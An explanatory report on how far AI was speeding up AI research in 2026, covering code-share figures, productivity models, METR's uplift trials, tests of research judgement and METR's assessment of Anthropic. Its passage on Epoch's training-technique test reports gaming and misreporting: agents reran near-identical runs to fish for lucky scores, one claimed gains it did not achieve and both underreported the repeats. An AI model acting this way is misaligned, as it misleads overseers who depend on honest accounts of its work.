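Sceptics can object that much of the evidence for even a moderate speed-up comes from companies that sell AI. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement, borrow Anthropic's stages of automation but decline to use its essay as evidence. They warn that outsiders can learn what happens inside the leading laboratories only from what the laboratories publish. Some of the published measures are also weak. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, but the company used a Claude model to judge which sessions succeeded.

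Some company figures deserve less suspicion than others. A firm trying to impress investors would be unlikely to invent a 1% saving in training time, and METR used Anthropic's internal data for its November estimate, even though the company redacted much of the evidence. Amdahl's law doesn't depend on company figures, but applying it to a laboratory requires knowing p, the share of research that AI speeds up. Companies publish much more about how fast AI codes than about how their researchers spend the rest of their time. In its note, METR credits the laboratories with releasing a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026 and asks them for more. A study of working time inside an AI laboratory, like Microsoft's in 2019, would help more than further counts of lines of code.

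## What the share of code written by AI says about productivity

A company can have AI write 80% of its code and get no more done than before. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20, while an agent writes the other 80. AI's share has gone from nothing to 80%, but the total is still 100 lines. If the engineer had kept writing 100 lines and the agent had added 400, AI's share would also be 80%, but with five times the output. The share of code written by AI is probably the most quoted figure in the debate over AI that builds itself, but it only measures how the coding is split between people and machines. To estimate productivity, we also need to know how much the total has grown, what the extra code is worth and how much of the job was coding before AI.

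### What each company counts

Anthropic's "more than 80%" figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company could attribute to Claude as of May 2026. Merged code has been added to the shared codebase, and production code is the code that the company's systems run on. Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production. The lower figure is also conservative because Anthropic's attribution system has gaps, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that ordinary software generated automatically. People therefore typed less than 20% of the merged code, perhaps much less. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

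The share of code written by AI doesn't show who did the thinking. If an engineer spends a morning designing a feature, describes it to Claude and sends back two drafts for changes, every line of the result still counts as Claude's. Claude "leads" only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Microsoft's best-known figure dates from April 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that software had written perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Taken literally, his estimate includes old code as well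 as new, so the share could stay low for years even if AI wrote every new line.

OpenAI has published detailed figures on how much its staff use AI, but these don't measure the share of code written by AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT produced for each employee. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. This does not mean 50 times as much software, because tokens include prose and commands as well as code, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) noted that all the data came from OpenAI.

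Surveys of the wider industry use other definitions of AI-written code. The software company Sonar asked people who write code or manage developers what share of their code in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI, and the average answer was 42%. In a survey for another software company, New Relic, two-thirds of 200 technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%, including code that AI had only reworked. As EconoTimes points out, averaging such percentages would not give a figure for the industry.

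These differences matter for judging a well-known forecast. In March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. The six months ended in September 2025. That autumn AI was writing half of Google's new code, and Sonar's survey found an average of 42% for the year, even though everyone surveyed already used AI at work.

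The forecast was much too early for the industry as a whole but close for Anthropic, where the company's stricter count had passed 80% by May 2026 and its leaders' broader count had reached 90%. Amodei was also right that programmers would still have work to do. Anthropic's engineers now direct AI and review the code it writes instead of typing it themselves, and one employee said they had last written code about five months earlier.

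### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports how much the total has grown, which removes the ambiguity in the 100-line example. The number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times its 2024 level. (The introduction to Anthropic's essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include part of the rise.) Since Claude wrote more than 80% of this larger total, only a small part of its code can have replaced lines that people used to type, and the rest must be additional.

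Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the 8 times figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has improved the program, but would score higher on a count of lines by adding 500 more. Lines also vary in quality. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by the following spring, though not all agree.

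Outside Anthropic, the amount of code has grown much faster than the amount of finished software, as it did in the study of developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. It seems very unlikely that programmers were producing 14 times as much useful software.

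In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. An earlier survey of power users, which Wunan discussed on the forum LessWrong, found a median estimate of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times for Claude Opus 4.5.

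Such surveys are easy to get wrong. METR reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the results provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse answer choices and Anthropic's framing of the survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

Even an accurate estimate of the productivity gain depends on how output is defined. METR distinguishes gains on tasks people would have done without AI, gains on the tasks they now choose to do with it, and gains in the value of their work. For example, Claude enormously sped up a set of API fixes at Anthropic that might have taken an engineer four years by hand. But Anthropic would not otherwise have assigned anyone to spend four years on them, which suggests that it valued the fixes at less than that amount of an engineer's time. When METR surveyed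 349 technical workers and asked about value separately from speed, the median respondent reported 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, though METR gave reasons to doubt even that gain.

### From code to research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what 8 times the code might imply for research at Anthropic. The first step converts code into researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what one researcher gets done. Kwa treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The formula is a standard one in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

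research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

If the amount of code grows 8-fold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. AI would then be as useful to Anthropic as making every researcher about 2.8 times as fast at everything.

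The second step converts researcher uplift into research speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the laboratory's overall pace. The speed-up is smaller than the uplift because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power held constant, a researcher uplift of 2.8 gives a research speed-up of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

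In this calculation, producing 8 times as much code makes a laboratory 1.8 times as fast, provided that each new line is worth as much as an old one. If the new lines are worth less, the calculation must start from a number below 8. The table also gives results for the case where AI needs more lines to do the same job, and for figures suggested by Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues.

| Assumption about the new code | Growth in code, adjusted | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
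|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and about half the code has very little value | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The figure of 1.83 comes from a METR trial in early 2025, in which developers wrote longer code when they could use AI. It is based on only ten developers, who used much older models, and has a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the figure "sketchy" and doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's count by more than about a factor of 2. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before.

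#### How much depends on the assumptions

The least certain number in the first step is the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. If coding had been 30% of the job, writing 8 times as much code would imply a researcher uplift of 1.9, and if it had been 70%, the uplift would be 4.3.

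Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job, which is surely too pessimistic. If it made researchers 1.3 times as productive there, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. But AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and when Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate, for coding agents alone, is about 2.5.

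The result of 2.8 is higher than the twofold limit that Amdahl's law sets on the gain from speeding up half of a job, but that limit applies only if the mix of tasks stays fixed. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort can change the mix, for example by running twenty quick tests instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. The Cobb–Douglas formula allows for a moderate amount of such substitution.

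Economists describe how easily one ingredient can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero the ingredients are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, while at high values they are nearly interchangeable, like butter and margarine. Nobody knows the right value for code and other research work. Kwa therefore tried a range, and the answer barely changed:

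| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster AI must have made coding | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

Every row of the table is consistent with 8 times the code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have all the code they can use and spend more of their time on other tasks. They could then produce 8 times the code only if AI had made coding vastly faster, and the time this frees raises their output. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough. These effects almost cancel out, so the uplift is similar in every row. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when code has grown about 7.4-fold, but the uplift is fairly stable for other amounts of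 growth too. With 4.4 times the code, the same formulas give an uplift between 2.0 and 2.2.

However, the model does not fit the data if the elasticity is zero. If AI reduced the time spent on coding to nothing, researchers could move all their time to the other half of the job and get twice as much of it done. They would then need only twice as much code, but Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much. Kwa concludes that code can replace some of the other work. This follows only if researchers divide their time sensibly, since otherwise they may be producing code they don't need.

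Kwa takes that possibility seriously and gives examples from METR of code that people would never have written by hand. They built a program to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Writing code with an agent can also be fun, which is another reason people might do too much of it.

Rush agreed that a twofold researcher uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from one measure. In a comment Kwa published with the analysis, Rush wrote that in the early days of recursive self-improvement "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Moderate allowances for wordiness and low-value code reduce the factor of 8 to about 2.5, and Kwa's case for an uplift above 2 then fails. Rush also questioned which people the figure covers. If most of the extra code comes from engineers who work on products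 such as Claude Code, the average overstates the gain to research.

Rush's objection is strong. Kwa's argument from the rapid growth in 2026 is a good reply to the charge of wordiness, but it doesn't address low-value code, which should become more common as code gets easier to produce. Anthropic could settle much of this by sampling merged changes and judging how many mattered to research.

The calculation does help explain why a company can produce 8 times as much code and report a far smaller effect on its progress. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5, higher than the figure in any of the three rows of Kwa's conversion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress had reached about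 twice the earlier pace, based on evidence that went well beyond counts of code.

### Timing the work

Measuring how long people take to do tasks with and without AI avoids the problems of counting lines of code. Between February and June 2025, METR ran such an experiment with sixteen experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

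This result describes tools that are now long out of date, though sceptics still cite it. It remains useful as a warning about surveys, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI helped. An error of the same size would not turn Anthropic's fourfold gain into a loss, but the developers' mistake is a good reason not to take that figure at face value.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which probably made AI's benefit look smaller than it was. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks METR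 had assigned to be done without it.

Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, since METR offered $50 an hour, down from $150. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR concluded that the raw results were probably a lower bound on the speedup. Its *Progress Report* (2026) stated that recent models do speed developers up materially. It also called the old method unreliable, as AI had become so useful to programmers that its effect was hard to measure.

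A US government order created a different kind of experiment in June 2026, when it cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used the model with 8,908 who had used the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. It measured the share of their pull requests, or proposed changes to a codebase, that were merged into the project within a week. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper also found that developers who had switched to newer models on other occasions merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who had not switched, which could also be due to chance.

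The title of Hua's paper is stronger than this evidence supports. In 95% of a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the person who opened the request also merged it, typically within half an hour and without anyone else's approval. In the upgrade comparison, about 95% of pull requests were already merged within a week, so a better model had almost no room to raise the rate. Merge counts also give a large, difficult change the same weight as a corrected typo. Hua has shown that merge counts hardly change with a better model, but this may reflect the limits of merge counts as much as those of the models.

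METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training, run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

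Because everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse the task or withhold it, as developers had done in the 2025 trial. But it also means that the 1.8 figure is the gain from one model to another, and the gain over working without AI could be considerably larger. The task was also close to ideal for an agent, since participants had a single number to improve and could check it by running the script. METR had already decided what they should work on, which is part of a researcher's job in an AI laboratory.

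## Whether AI can do the parts of research that are not coding

If AI stays weak at research judgement, meaning choosing experiments and interpreting their results, automated coding will make researchers faster without replacing them. If skill at coding carries over to judgement, or if companies can train judgement separately, one of the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion disappears. In a variety of tests by companies and outside researchers during 2026, models usually did much better when someone gave them a goal and a way to measure progress than when they had to work out what a good result would be.

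### Why checkable work is easier to train for

Much of the recent progress in AI coding came from reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt a model makes. Programs can provide those scores for code. A model can write the same function a thousand times in an afternoon while a set of tests scores each version within seconds, at almost no cost and by the same standard.

Researchers learn slowly, if they learn it at all, whether a research direction was a good choice. Suppose a laboratory has two ideas for improving a model and enough chips to pursue only one. It picks the first, and six months later the model is slightly better. Nobody knows whether the second idea would have done more, or whether the first worked only because an unusually good engineer took it on. After half a year, the laboratory has one unreliable score, and reinforcement learning needs thousands. Experts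 could score the ideas in advance, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

This is why Salvaggio doubts that progress in coding will spread, and the evidence so far partly supports him. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on the WeirdML V2 test had not accelerated in the same way. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for that kind of test. However, it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so it could have missed a change.

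Training on tasks with checkable results probably teaches some judgement. An agent repairing a large program has to decide where to look first, which error messages to ignore and when a theory about the bug is wrong. Training rewards good decisions whenever they lead to a passed test. But these decisions produce results within hours, on a task that somebody else has set. Chan and colleagues say the key question is how widely learning from fast, checkable feedback will work.

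### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics shows how far such training can go. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. In the same month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. In October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

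These results show that AI is good at more than software, and at more than routine work. Experts had failed to find such proofs for decades. Searching for one also takes a kind of judgement, because a computer can confirm that an intermediate step is valid but not that it will help complete the proof.

Even so, few fields suit this kind of training better. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its language and rejects the proof if any step fails. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. A checker also makes frequent failure less of a problem. OpenAI's model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, which is a very good result if a program can pick out the successes. If a research team's assistant were right one time in eleven and the team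 had no quick way to tell when, the team would spend most of its time checking the assistant's work.

People had also chosen the problems, and generations of mathematicians had already established that the Riemann hypothesis mattered. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. The three human authors on the paper about the method credited AI with the main ideas and said their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. In May, an Anthropic employee described nearly the reverse there, with humans having the ideas and models implementing and testing them. This may be because a mathematical problem already specifies what would count as an answer, whereas people doing AI research often have to work that out.

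### Choosing the next experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents ran a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

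The agents designed every experiment themselves, so they did much more than write code. But two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) came closer to testing judgement separately from coding skill. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so a model could not improve its result just by programming better. Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts and found it 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies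 that the best model then was only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

TasteVal is the strongest evidence that the gap is closing. It is also relevant to the limits that Amdahl's law sets, because a laboratory that chooses better experiments can waste less of its chip supply, which faster coding can't increase.

Anthropic's next-step test drew on sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, such as a training run that kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and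 Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

The human's choice had room for improvement in all 129 cases, so these percentages don't show how often Claude would beat the researchers overall. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would beat the researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions had room for improvement. The judge also knew how the human's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. All the models faced the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% still shows that newer models are better at avoiding some of the mistakes that researchers make.

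### Research without a score

Many research questions come without a measure of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data of an unfamiliar kind. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model usage, and money for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

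They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering well. With almost no help, they had surveyed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Their opening hypotheses even resembled those of the human researchers.

The agents' decisions were much worse. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tested six statistics of its own design, found that none of them worked and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

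Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have long argued that AI will not take over research suddenly, were on the team. But not every result matched the team's expectations. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about engineering wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The team also repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

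A score doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the human technique, each had 3,000 hours of chip time. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Fable 5's method achieved none, contrary to the model's claim. Each test of a training technique takes a lot of computing and its result depends partly on luck, so agents learn much less from such tests than from quick tests of code.

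Both models also exploited that luck by repeating almost identical training runs until one happened to score better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its repeats at all. If researchers have to check every result for this kind of selection, they lose much of the time the agent saved them.

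Lack of ideas was only part of the problem, because two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still could not match the human technique's results even though it was probably in their training data. METR (2026) had found a different weakness when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

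AI agents that also choose the research question may prefer safe ones. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents wrote five papers on questions they had set themselves, and two AI models from other developers reviewed them. The reviewers' average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the experiment's design. AI reviewers may be unreliable judges of novelty, but these had no obvious reason to be harsh.

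### Recognising good research

An agent with poor judgement could still be useful if it produced a hundred proposals and another AI picked the best. That works only if AI can recognise good research, and the results on tests of this ability are the least encouraging.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on AI abilities, included work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some of their other abilities kept growing exponentially. METR's staff design such tests for a living and are probably demanding judges. But the failure matters particularly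 for AI research, because a good test turns a vague goal into something a program can mark. If models could write such tests, they could help create the training they lack.

Anthropic's researchers built a test called TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) to measure whether models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better. They first checked whether people can. Experienced researchers' initial ratings agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the raters discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only those the raters felt sure about. For the 92 pairs in the final test, Anthropic estimates that a researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

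The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored close to 50% and a third scored lower. With 92 pairs, luck alone could move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the drop doesn't prove that newer models have worse judgement, and even the 60% may have been little better than guessing. Still, these models came out during months of very rapid progress in coding and mathematics, and their scores show no similar progress on this test.

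TASTE measures agreement with experts, and experts can be wrong. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which produced the better research. A model with unusual but excellent judgement would get a low score, although no other evidence suggests that today's models have such judgement.

### How much of AI research needs this judgement

Together, the tests suggest that models have become good at choosing experiments within a problem someone has defined, sometimes better than experts, but are still poor at deciding which problems are worth the effort. Some of the difference may come from the age of the models. Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 in the summer, and at the rate of improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, a few months matter a great deal. Wang's results are harder to explain this way because they come from some of the newest models available.

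How much this weakness will slow AI companies depends on what their researchers do. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from open-ended research and how much from steady gains on known measures. If most of it comes from such gains, as Anthropic believes, AI could take over most of the work while still failing tests like theirs.

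The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%, which seems to support this. Chan and colleagues describe the share only as a proportion of "R&D work", but its meaning depends heavily on what Anthropic counts. If it counts tasks, a ten-minute repair counts the same as a month-long study, and the share can rise because staff hand over more small jobs. If it counts hours or value, 26% is a much larger part of what the company does.

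Under high-level supervision, people still choose the goal. But an agent that works for a day without help has to make many smaller choices, and the rise suggests that Anthropic's staff increasingly trust agents with those choices. The figure is therefore consistent with the results on choosing experiments, but it is weaker evidence about choosing problems.

OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Agents can therefore succeed at some research tasks while still failing at difficult programming, so AI still has to improve at coding as well as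 judgement.

Results from outside the AI companies are similarly uneven. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch tested models on its own regular tasks, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

Training might also produce the missing judgement directly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI able to judge research reliably could supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs, and progress could then be quick. The AI reviewers in their experiment were right to keep rejecting the agents' two papers, which were both bad. The experiment therefore could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

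## Whether faster AI research keeps getting faster

Suppose AI lets a laboratory make a year's progress in six months. If every later step of the same size also takes six months, the speed-up happened only once. If the next step takes four months and the one after that less than three, the speed-up is compounding, and an intelligence explosion becomes possible. The two cases look the same during the first six months. By late 2026 at least one company had probably reached about twice its earlier pace, and the dispute had shifted to what would follow.

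### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

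METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based partly on unreleased models. An earlier estimate in an Anthropic document was about 1.7, and Mowshowitz attributes the higher figure to the additional internal models that METR could include.

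METR settled on an estimate of "around twice", but the confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, it suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so 1.4 could understate its progress.

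METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably played a part when it began in late 2025. People still direct the central work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

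Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes forecasts, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and the details behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

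METR disclosed pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make the assessment more credible, but they can't replace the missing data. The benchmarks are also limited because they consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of them.

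### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a slightly smaller effect from AI. The company wrote in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which would also be true of 1.2.

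In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had raised a related objection to Anthropic's previous risk report in May, saying its argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

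The August statement and the November assessment are closer than they look, because they use different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic's pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then make the company about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project calculated a similar figure, 1.7, from the same assessment.

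Anthropic's safety policy also sets a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research caused this, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

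On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement. It also isn't a claim that progress is compounding, since a laboratory that doubled its pace once and never sped up again would meet the threshold too.

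### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI measured all 13 on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training.

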